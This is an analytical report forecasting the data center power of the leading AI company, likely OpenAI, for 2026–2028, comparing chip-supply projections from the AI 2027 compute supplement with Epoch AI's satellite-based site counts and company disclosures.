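# Forecasts of the leading AI company's data center power, 2026–2028

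## What is being forecast and how the gigawatts are counted

A data center is a building full of computers, and the electricity it can deliver to them limits how many AI chips it can run. The AI industry therefore measures the size of data centers in watts. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Watts measure the rate of energy use, so a site that draws 1 GW constantly for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of energy.

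The forecasts cover how many gigawatts of data center power the leading AI company will have between 2026 and 2028. "Leading" means having the most computing power for its own AI research and products, whatever the quality of its models. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of AI development, gives that company the invented name OpenBrain. The real candidates are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), and SpaceX (which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI).

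A forecaster would rather know how many chips each company has and how fast they are, but companies seldom publish that. Power is easier to observe from outside. Construction shows up in satellite images, and companies quote their contracts in gigawatts. The unit is also the same for Nvidia's chips, Google's and Amazon's. The drawback is that a watt buys more computing every year as chips improve. OpenAI's power capacity grew about 9.5-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, while its computing power grew roughly 17-fold by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI.)

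### The starting point

In January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer reported the company's year-end power as 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025 (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). No other frontier developer has disclosed its power over time.

The early figures are coarse, and measuring the bars on OpenAI's chart doesn't make them more precise, because the bars match the rounded labels, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and 0.6 anything from 0.55 to 0.65, then growth during 2024 was between 2.2-fold and 4.3-fold. A person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans gave the technology news site The Information a figure of 230 MW for the start of 2024, which would narrow the range to between 2.4-fold and 2.8-fold. "Tripling every year" is a fair summary of two data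 points, but forecasts that extend it to 2028 should account for the uncertainty in the first one.

The usual figure for Anthropic, 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, is an estimate from its rival OpenAI. OpenAI compared it with its own 1.9 GW in an April 2026 memo to investors, which Kim reviewed and reported on in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Both companies were then nearing a stock market listing (Quartz, 2026), and OpenAI had an obvious reason to make the gap look wide.

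If the memo's figure for Anthropic is wrong, Anthropic's spending suggests that it is too high. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, but the memo's 1.4 GW is 74% of OpenAI's 1.9 GW. Epoch AI says the difference could arise because Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year and relies on cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google. A figure far below 1 GW is hard to believe, because a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had over 600 MW by late 2025. Epoch AI uses a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.9 GW for Anthropic.

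### Which gigawatts

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment. Facility power also includes cooling, conversion losses and other overhead. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE) and is typically 1.1 to 1.4 at AI sites.

If OpenAI's 1.9 GW is IT power, utilities must supply its facilities with 1.9 × 1.2 = 2.28 GW at a PUE of 1.2, or 1.9 × 1.4 = 2.66 GW at a PUE of 1.4. If the 1.9 GW is facility power, the computers have 1.36 to 1.58 GW at the same PUEs.

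Confusing IT power with facility power can make it look as if a company missed a target. In 2025 The Information's source said that OpenAI expected to finish the year with about 2.4 GW, and OpenAI later disclosed 1.9 GW. OpenAI may have fallen a fifth short, or the source may have been counting facility power, since 1.9 GW of IT power comes to about 2.4 GW at a PUE of 1.26. The two numbers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

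The forecasts are of capacity, which is the most power a site can use. Draw, which grid planners need to know, is the power a site uses at a given moment. It runs below capacity because chips sit idle at times. When Epoch AI writes of the computing that a lab "uses", it means the computing available to the lab, and it does not estimate how heavily the lab uses its chips.

The widest gaps between figures come from mixing up stages of construction. Operational capacity is usable today. Contracted capacity is what a company has signed for, whether or not anyone has built it. End-state capacity is what a site should have when its planned construction is finished, such as the 401 MW that the developer TeraWulf is to supply to Anthropic from a site in Kentucky. In 2025 OpenAI had contracts for around 8 GW by 2028, more than four times the 1.9 GW it would be running at the end of 2025. By September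 2026 Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8 GW in eleven months, on top of 1 to 2 GW secured earlier, according to a tally by The Information relayed by 龙玥 in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. Comparing Anthropic's 14.8 GW of contracts with OpenAI's 1.9 GW of operational capacity would misleadingly make Anthropic look nearly eight times as large.

In company statements, the verb is often the only sign of what stage the capacity has reached. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that Stargate, the company's infrastructure program, began in January 2025 with a commitment to "securing" 10 GW in the United States by 2029. A company can secure a gigawatt by signing a contract, years before any chip runs on it.

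A company's total covers all its sites and all its work, and a single training run is a small part of it. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users. The largest training run that Meta disclosed that year used 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 46 MW at the power per chip that Epoch AI assumes, while Meta had owned the equivalent of more than 700,000 H100s at the end of 2024. The company that uses the largest site also doesn't necessarily have the largest total. The Indiana campus that serves Anthropic is more powerful than OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, but OpenAI had the bigger fleet at the end of 2025.

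### From gigawatts to chips

Analysts compare companies that use different hardware by converting their power into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips that would have the same rated performance. Epoch AI rates chips by their 8-bit operations per second, and an H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion. The calculation for OpenAI at the end of 2025 follows.

1. Start from 1,900 MW and allow for rounding, which moves the figure by about 34 MW either way.
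2. Multiply by a factor for the meaning of the number. Epoch AI puts 90% odds on IT power, which leaves the figure almost unchanged, and 10% on facility power, in which case it divides by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7. The median factor is 0.99.
3. Multiply by a factor for errors in OpenAI's own total, with a median of 1.04 and a range of 0.90 to 1.20. The result is 1,950 MW of IT power, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.
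4. Split each year's added megawatts among chip models in proportion to what Nvidia sold, after a deployment lag. That lag is the time between the sale of a chip and its first use in a data center, and Epoch AI assumes half a quarter to two quarters.
5. Turn megawatts into chips. An H100 takes 1,275 W including its share of the server, and a further 14% for other IT equipment brings it to 1,453 W. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, takes 2,090 W by the same method and counts as 2.53 H100e.

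The estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Dividing 1.9 GW by 1.74 million gives about 1.1 kilowatts (kW) per H100e.

The size of that is easy to check by hand. The OpenAI model has about 1.48 H100-generation chips for each Blackwell chip. Together they draw 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 = 4,240 W and supply 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e, or 1.06 kW per H100e. The rest of the difference presumably comes from older, less efficient A100 chips, which this calculation leaves out.

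The 1.1 kW figure assumes that OpenAI received the same mix of chips as Nvidia's average customer. If OpenAI got Blackwells early, the 1.9 GW supported more compute than Epoch AI's median estimate. The figure also describes the 2025 fleet. A GB200 needs only about 0.83 kW per H100e, so applying 1.1 kW to the gigawatts of 2027 will understate the compute.

Epoch AI puts 90% odds on the 1.9 GW being IT power, for two reasons. Technology companies quote IT power more often, and reading the figure as facility power gives a surprisingly low result of just over 1 million H100e. The second reason depends on the PUE. A result close to 1 million requires a PUE near 1.7, which would be poor for an AI site. A PUE between 1.2 and 1.4 gives 1.24 to 1.45 million, which is low but not absurd.

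Spending data help somewhat in deciding whether the 1.9 GW is IT power or facility power. Epoch AI took OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, estimated the rate of spending at the end of each year, and divided by the going price of a chip-hour. That gave 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The median is close to the figure implied by IT power, but the interval also includes the figure implied by facility power. The estimates for the end of 2024 agree less closely, with 506,000 H100e based on spending and 384,000 based on power. The 1.9 GW is more likely to be IT power, though a statement from OpenAI would be better evidence than either argument.

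### Whose gigawatts

Gigawatts have to be counted by use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing and a count by ownership would give them almost none. Friar describes OpenAI's policy as "partnering rather than owning". Anthropic's prospectus shows that it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Its suppliers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Anthropic will lease even its planned "Anthropic Direct" data centers, which partners will secure and manage, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

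Under that rule, a single rental deal can move a whole data center from one company's total to another's. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its older campus in Memphis, with about 280,000 H100e. SpaceX still owns the chips, but they now count toward Anthropic's total. Adding owners' figures to users' figures would count them twice.

Google is the hardest company to count because it rents much of its AI computing to cloud customers and uses some of the rest for advertising, search and other products. It owned around a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI starts from the 4.98 million H100e Google owned and counts 69% as operational, which leaves 3.42 million. Google has said that about half its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. Epoch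 AI's median guess is that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall (0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57%). That gives DeepMind 1.58 million H100e, which is very roughly 1.6 GW of IT power at Epoch AI's rate of about 1,000 H100e per megawatt for Google's chips.

| Developer | H100e at end of 2025, median (90% interval) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Its own power disclosure |
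| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79) | Company statements about its sites |

OpenAI's lead in these Epoch AI estimates depends on the estimate that DeepMind's share of Google's operational chips is 46%. At 51%, DeepMind would match OpenAI's median, and Epoch AI's interval for the share runs from 32% to 67%. All of Google's operational chips together come to about twice OpenAI's total.

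There is also a dispute over whether to count computers that cloud providers use to run a lab's models for their own customers. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure service. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that including that capacity might add 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%. The case for including it is that it serves OpenAI's models and has earned OpenAI revenue. However, OpenAI does not control the machines, cannot switch them to research, and has received no share of the revenue since a renegotiation in April 2026. Leaving them out seems right for a forecast of what a company can devote to its own research and products.

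Epoch AI counts the equivalent capacity for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, because Anthropic pays its cloud partners for it and books all the revenue. It made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. Counted this way, OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's computing. The ratio is about 1.6 if such capacity is excluded for both companies, and 1.8 if it is included for both, using 25% for OpenAI. OpenAI is ahead in all three cases, but the choice of ratio changes the forecast date at which Anthropic catches up.

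The ranking at the end of 2025 may have changed during 2026. Josh You of Epoch AI reported in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI is still the natural test case for a forecast because its past capacity is on record.

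## Forecasting from chip supply: the AI 2027 compute supplement

In the chip-supply method, a forecaster estimates the leading company's data center power from how many AI chips the world will make, how many of them the company will get, and how much power each one needs. Dean (2025) used this method in *Compute Forecast*, the April 2025 supplement on computing power to the AI 2027 scenario, and forecast around 10 GW for the leading company in December 2027.

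### From factories to a world total

Dean first looked for what would limit chip output. The tighter limits were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. There was more room to expand the supply of silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. In 2023 AI chips took at most 3% of the N5 and N3 production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. Even if AI chip output doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of those lines by 2027.

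TSMC planned to expand packaging capacity by a factor of 1.6 a year, and the memory maker SK Hynix expected HBM demand to grow at the same rate. Dean guessed that both companies would double their raw capacity every year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. That gives 1.67, and Dean uses 1.65. The two adjustments nearly cancel, so the forecast growth in chip output is close to the suppliers' own figure of 1.6.

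Chips also improve. Dean took Epoch AI's historical trend, in which performance per unit of chip area grows 1.35-fold a year, and checked it against Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. Dean expected a Rubin chip to have six times the performance of an H100 on 2.4 times the silicon, a 2.5-fold improvement per unit of area in three years. This is close to the trend's three-year growth of 1.35³, or 2.46-fold. Multiplying the 1.35-fold annual improvement by the 1.65-fold annual growth in output gives combined growth of about 2.2-fold a year.

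Dean estimates that the world will make 9 million H100-sized pieces of silicon in 2025, 16 million in 2026 and 25 million in 2027. Multiplying these by the chips' average efficiency relative to an H100, which is 1.22, 1.64 and 2.4 in those years, gives roughly 11, 25 and 60 million H100e of new chips. Dean adds each year's output to the existing stock and assumes that a chip is usable for about four years. The resulting world total is 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027.

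Dean assumes 750 W per H100e in 2025, 700 W in 2026 and 550 W in 2027, and gives world power totals of 15, 29 and 62 GW. The 2027 total is higher than the 55 GW that 100 million H100e would need at 550 W each. It makes sense if the 550 W applies only to the 60 million H100e added in 2027, which would need 33 GW on top of the 29 GW already running. The same rule gives 16 and 30 GW for 2025 and 2026, close to Dean's figures. On that reading, the average H100e at the end of 2027 needs 620 W.

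### The leading company's share

For illustration, Dean assumed that OpenAI would be the leading company. It had about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, about 5% of the world's stock. In Dean's table of training runs, the leader's share is 9% around the end of 2025, 14% from April 2026 to March 2027, and 18% in the last months of 2027. Dean puts the largest two or three developers at 15–20% each at the end of 2027. Multiplying the world totals by the leader's share gives the leader's computing capacity and power.

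| End of year | World stock (H100e) | World power | Leader's share | Leader's stock (H100e) | Leader's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 15 GW | 9% | 1.6 million | 1.4 GW |
| 2026 | 40 million | 29 GW | 14% | 5.6 million | 4.1 GW |
| 2027 | 100 million | 62 GW | 15–20% | 15–20 million | 9.3–12.4 GW |

Dean's "around 10GW" is toward the lower end of the last range and corresponds to a share of 16%. Dean also describes it as about 0.8% of a projected US generating capacity of 1,350 GW, which would be 10.8 GW, consistent with the first figure.

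These power figures stop at December 2027. After that, Dean expected wafer supply to limit chip production, slowing growth in output from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If chip efficiency and energy efficiency keep improving at the rates Dean assumed, the world would add about 100 million H100e in 2028 at roughly 440 W each. That would add 44 GW to the 62 GW, for a total of 106 GW, and the leading company's 15–20% share would be 16 to 21 GW. This extension is cruder than the forecast for 2027 because it counts every old chip as still running and compounds any error in the earlier years.

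### The scenario's higher figures

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger OpenBrain than its compute supplement implies. A footnote about late 2025 gives the company 2.5 million H100e and 2 GW, with enough construction under way to at least double that through 2026. The key metrics panel on the scenario's website puts OpenBrain at 6 GW in 2026 and the whole world at 38 GW, while Dean's tables in the supplement imply 4.1 GW and 29 GW.

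OpenBrain has about 1.5 times as much power in the scenario as in the supplement at the end of both 2025 and 2026. With power tripling every year, the scenario is about four months ahead of the supplement.

A difference between IT power and facility power doesn't fully explain the discrepancy. An overhead factor of 1.3 would raise the world's 29 GW to 38 GW but the leader's 4.1 GW to only 5.3 GW, and Dean's rows already refer to data center power. I'm not confident, but the most likely cause is that the panel and the supplement came from different versions of the model. They also differ in other figures, such as OpenBrain's 2026 revenue, which is $35 billion in the panel and $45 billion in the supplement.

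### The forecast against the end of 2025

Dean's chip forecasts were fairly accurate. Dean forecast that the world would have 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Google's share of around a quarter implies that it had roughly 20 million. Dean's share for OpenAI implied 1.6 million H100e, and Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.74 million.

The power forecast was less accurate. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW, about 40% more than the 1.4 GW in the table. OpenAI's fleet was slightly larger than forecast, but that explains only about 7 percentage points of the gap. Most of the gap comes from the power per H100e, which was about 1.1 kW rather than the 0.83 kW that Dean's world totals imply.

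Dean assumes that an H100 in a data center needs 1,000 W, compared with Epoch AI's 1,453 W, and that a Blackwell chip needs 1,700 W, compared with 2,090 W. For OpenAI's mix of chips, Dean's wattages average 0.80 kW per H100e, while Epoch AI's average 1.06 kW. Dean's power estimate would therefore have been too low even with perfect knowledge of which chips OpenAI had.

The forecast may have missed by more than 40%, because Dean's wattages seem to be for facility power. OpenAI probably had about 2.3 GW of facility power, assuming a PUE of 1.2.

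However, this test of the wattage is only partly independent, because Epoch AI derived OpenAI's chip count from the same 1.9 GW. If Dean's 0.83 kW per H100e were right, the 1.9 GW would support 2.3 million H100e, and Dean's error would be in the number of chips. The separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending favors the higher wattage but doesn't rule out the lower one.

The scenario's footnote has the opposite pattern. Its 2 GW was very close to OpenAI's 1.9 GW because two errors cancelled out. It had 2.5 million H100e running on that power, over 40% more than Epoch AI's median, but assumed too few watts for each one.

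The AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It rated compute growth as "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run, but found that quantitative progress overall ran at about 65% of the predicted speed. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, which supports the assumption that a leading company could pay for a growing share of the world's chips. The post gives no revised gigawatt figures for 2026 or 2027, but the group expects growth in training compute to slow.

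Agreement with later forecasts is weaker evidence when they rely on Dean's work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, for example, extends the projection of world computing to 2031 but draws heavily on that work, so it isn't an independent check on the method.

Dean also forecasts that AI will use about 50 GW in the United States by 2027, well above the 20 to 30 GW that Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives for late that year. A leader with 10 GW, all of it in the United States, would have a fifth of Dean's US total but between a third and a half of Epoch AI's. The bottom of Epoch AI's range now looks too low. At OpenAI's 1.1 kW per H100e, the 20 million H100e that existed worldwide at the end of 2025 already come to 22 GW, and Dean puts more than 80% of the 2027 worldwide total in the United States.

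### How much the wattage matters

If Dean is right about the chips and the leading company has 18 million H100e at the end of 2027 (18% of 100 million), its power depends on the watts per H100e.

| Power per H100e | Where the figure comes from | Power for 18 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 340 W | Epoch AI's 2028 projection for Stargate New Mexico | 6 GW |
| 550 W | Dean's figure for 2027 | 10 GW |
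| 1,090 W | OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 | 20 GW |

The 340 W comes from dividing the 1,750 MW that Epoch AI projects for the New Mexico site by its projected 5.1 million H100e.

A real fleet mixes old and new chips, so neither 6 GW nor 20 GW is a sensible forecast. Modeling the fleet's growth year by year is better.

1. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.74 million H100e on 1.9 GW.
2. Reaching Dean's 5.6 million by the end of 2026 takes another 3.9 million. If these are Blackwell chips at 0.83 kW per H100e, they need 3.2 GW, for a total of 5.1 GW.
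3. Reaching 18 million by the end of 2027 takes another 12.4 million. At Dean's 550 W they need 6.8 GW, for a total of 11.9 GW. At 340 W the total is 9.3 GW.
4. If Rubin arrives late and the 2027 additions are all Blackwells, they need 10.3 GW, and the total is 15.4 GW.

Using realistic wattages for the chips already installed therefore raises the end-2026 figure from about 4 GW to about 5 GW. This is closer to the outside forecasts cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. The 2027 figure stays near Dean's 10 GW only if most of the new chips are much more efficient than Blackwell.

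Forecasters can avoid some of this trouble by using the rated power of each type of chip instead of an average wattage. Epoch AI estimates the power of the world's existing AI chips this way, multiplying each type's quarterly sales by its rated power. Using this method for a forecast requires guessing which chips will sell in 2027, but it makes that guess explicit.

A deeper problem with deriving power from chip supply is that Dean's method assumes packaging and memory are scarce and that someone will build enough data centers for all the chips produced. If grid connections and buildings are scarcer, higher wattage per H100e reduces the number of chips a company can run instead of increasing its total power. A company with 10 GW of sites could run 18 million H100e at 550 W each, but only about 9 million at 1,090 W.

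### Inputs that depend on fast AI progress

In AI 2027, AI systems automate much of AI research during 2027. Dean describes the estimates of chip production and distribution as relatively independent of this scenario, and the later parts of the supplement, including the power section, as far more conditional on it. But much of the 10 GW forecast does not depend on that automation, because the figure is mostly chip production multiplied by the leading company's share.

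One input, chip efficiency in 2027, does depend on the scenario. Dean raised it from 2.2 to 2.4 times an H100 on the assumption that AI would help design specialized chips. This assumption makes little difference. Without it, the world makes 55 million H100e in 2027 instead of 60 million, and the stock reaches 95 million instead of 100 million.

The leader's share matters much more. Dean expected a leading company to start building its own data centers in late 2026 and to acquire about 6% of the world's AI computing for around $90 billion. Dean assumed annualized revenue of $50 billion by the end of 2026 and AI that could help design chips. Dean also expected a lead in AI to compound, as automated research and higher revenue brought the leader more computing. The leader would have 8.7 GW of the 62 GW at the end of 2027 if its share stalled at 14%, or 5.6 GW if it stayed at 9%.

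Someone also has to pay for the data centers, whether the company owns or rents them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so 10 GW would cost around $300 billion. Dean forecast that the leading company would earn $140 billion in 2027. It could finance the data centers if investors expected its growth to continue, which is again an assumption about AI progress.

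Dean also discusses at length how OpenBrain would divide its computers among training, experiments and running automated researchers. The company would need the same power capacity even if all of those guesses were wrong.

### The 70 GW error

In a Substack post, Friedman wrote that OpenBrain operates 100 million H100e by 2027 and would draw 70 GW at full load, far more than the supplement forecasts. The 100 million is Dean's figure for the whole world. The 70 GW works out to 700 W per H100e, the rated power of a single H100 chip, so it also ignores the efficiency of newer chips. A commenter pointed out that in the last months of 2027 OpenBrain has only 18% of a world stock of 80 million H100e, or 14.4 million.

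The scenario itself may have led to the mistake. In the main text of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's computing in August 2027. But a footnote about Agent-4, the AI system OpenBrain develops a month later, gives "the project" 100 million H100e. This is more than a typo, because in the same footnote a large part of the cluster trains Agent-4 in about three weeks. The training takes 4 × 10²⁸ operations, which would occupy an entire fleet of 14.4 million H100e for more than eleven weeks.

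Even the scenario's most extreme contingency plan wouldn't bring OpenBrain to 70 GW. Under that plan, the US government would seize rival companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of world computing to 50%, or 31 GW of Dean's 62 GW.

The commenter who corrected Friedman also read a figure of 5.4 GW for December 2027 from the supplement's power section, and calculated a peak of 7.7 GW. The 7.7 GW is close to the 7.9 GW that 14.4 million H100e would need at 550 W each. The 5.4 GW is inconsistent with the rest of the supplement. Spread over 15 million H100e, it comes to only 360 W each, whereas Dean expects Rubin chips to need 550 W. It is 70% of 7.7 GW, so it might represent average draw. Dean's stated 10 GW fits the chip numbers much better as a forecast of capacity.

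## Counting power site by site: Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis

Counting sites tests the chip-supply method's assumption that someone will build enough data centers. A large data center usually takes more than a year to build and is hard to hide, so much of the capacity that will run in 2027 is already visible from above. Epoch AI publishes its count and its reasoning for each site, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, sells access to most of its count.

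### From a satellite image to megawatts

The procedure in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes down to five steps.

1. Find the site. Researchers start from company announcements, news and permits, then search satellite images. Large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.
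2. Date the construction. Free, low-resolution images show when crews clear land and finish roofs. Sharper paid images show how many fans each cooling unit has. Air-quality permits list the backup generators, though at the largest sites these often cover only part of the load.
3. Estimate IT power. Epoch AI multiplies the capacity of each cooling unit by the number of units, then divides by an overhead factor, because the cooling also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. If it knows the chips, it instead multiplies their number by the power each one needs. Chip counts give more reliable results, but companies seldom publish them.
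4. Multiply by PUE to get facility power. The default is 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else.
5. Project the rest of the construction from how long similar buildings took to get from the same stage to operation.

The cooling method closely matched permit data at a Google site in Omaha. Epoch AI estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from the site's seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

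Epoch AI expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An estimate of 1,000 MW therefore implies a likely range of roughly 700 to 1,400 MW. In checks against other evidence, the cooling model's results fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value. These checks somewhat overstate the model's accuracy because Epoch AI had tuned it on the same reference data. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling model doesn't work on standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

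### Stargate Abilene, building by building

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is a good example because it has eight similar buildings and several companies have discussed it. Crusoe, the developer, reported 103 MW of IT power per building. Epoch AI thinks the first building holds about 50,000 Blackwell chips, which at 2,090 W each need 104.5 MW, close to Crusoe's figure.

Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW, which implies a PUE of 1.43. The remaining step is to decide when each building started operating, as the timeline in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* shows.

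| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Satellite image and Crusoe's announcement |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | State building filing |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | Estimate, a month after Oracle reported 200 MW |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | Statement by Oracle, which owns the chips |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | Estimate from the pace of Building 3 |

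The last row is the least certain. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly the same as Building 3 had the previous September, and Epoch AI assumed it would take the same seven months to finish. But the table has Building 3 starting in late May, eight months after September, and the same gap would move Building 8 to late November. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. The site therefore certainly had 618 MW in September and probably has 824 MW now.

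### Adding up one company's sites

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of facility power. Epoch estimates that the database includes 46% of the world's operating AI computing, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, sites below about 100 MW and projects that haven't started construction. Epoch often can't tell how tenants divide a shared site.

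A site-by-site count can fall well short of a company's reported total. OpenAI reported having 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. In data that Epoch AI published in September 2026 with an analysis of power records, the sites OpenAI used alone had 605 MW at the end of 2025, and sites it probably shared with Microsoft had another 523 MW. Crediting OpenAI with all of the shared capacity gives 1.13 GW, or 59% of what the company reported.

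In the same data, these and newer OpenAI sites total 3.2 GW by the end of 2026. There are two simple ways to correct for the missing sites.

- Add the growth at tracked sites, about 2.05 GW, to the disclosed 1.9 GW. This gives about 4.0 GW, which is probably low because it assumes that OpenAI added nothing anywhere else.
- Assume that Epoch AI still tracks 59% of OpenAI's capacity. This gives 5.4 GW, which is probably high because big new sites are easier to find than small old ones.

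The 5.1 GW estimate from chip supply, using realistic wattages, is near the top of this range. Both corrections include all of Microsoft's shared capacity in OpenAI's total, which is another reason to prefer the lower half of the range.

### The largest sites now and in 2028

On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 MW of operational IT power. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis was second with 946 MW, and Abilene was third with 824 MW. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which put the site first. In August, Epoch AI had expected no further growth there until February 2027.

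The order is different for computing power. Abilene has 1.02 million H100e and New Carlisle has 0.82 million, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less computing per watt.

These are the five largest sites by projected end-state capacity:

| Site | Users | IT power, late November 2026 | End state | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft and probably OpenAI | 369 MW | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
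| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 0 | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | Meta | 0 | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

No single site comes close to the 10 GW that Dean forecast for the leading company in December 2027. The largest site on this list at that date would be Colossus 2, and 10 GW is more than six times the power it would have when complete.

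The 2028 figures depend on rough assumptions about construction speed. New Carlisle's last 14 buildings were at the foundation stage in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* assumes they will take another 22 months, because the first 16 took that long. For Fairwater Wisconsin, Epoch AI assumes nine buildings will take an average of two years from grading.

Plans also change. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that Fairwater Wisconsin would reach 3.3 GW by late 2027. The current plan comes to about 2.7 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2, with completion in May 2028. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* records that Microsoft redesigned the site in the meantime, so better satellite images in 2025 would not have prevented the error.

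### How the first gigawatt dates turned out

In November 2025 Epoch AI named five sites that would probably reach 1 GW between January and July 2026. It specified total facility power, but Data Center Richness' newsletter article *Data Centers 2026* described the timeline as one for IT power, which would make the forecasts look much worse. A site needs only 714 MW of IT power to reach 1 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4, or 833 MW at 1.2.

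| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | What happened by Epoch AI's later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 (910 MW of IT power, 1.09 GW at a PUE of 1.2) |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 (946 MW, 1.32 GW at 1.4) |
| Microsoft Fayetteville, now listed as Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | Not reached by late November (636 MW, 0.76 GW at 1.2) |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached by late November (676 MW, 0.81 GW at 1.2) |
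| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | About November 2026 (824 MW, 1.15 GW at 1.4) |

Three sites reached the expected size two to four months late. The other two would still fall short at a PUE of 1.4. Epoch AI expects its dates to be within six months of the actual dates 80% of the time, and three out of five is close to that for such a small sample. But every error was in the same direction. Anyone using Epoch AI's dates for 2027 should probably add about three months and allow for some sites never reaching the expected size.

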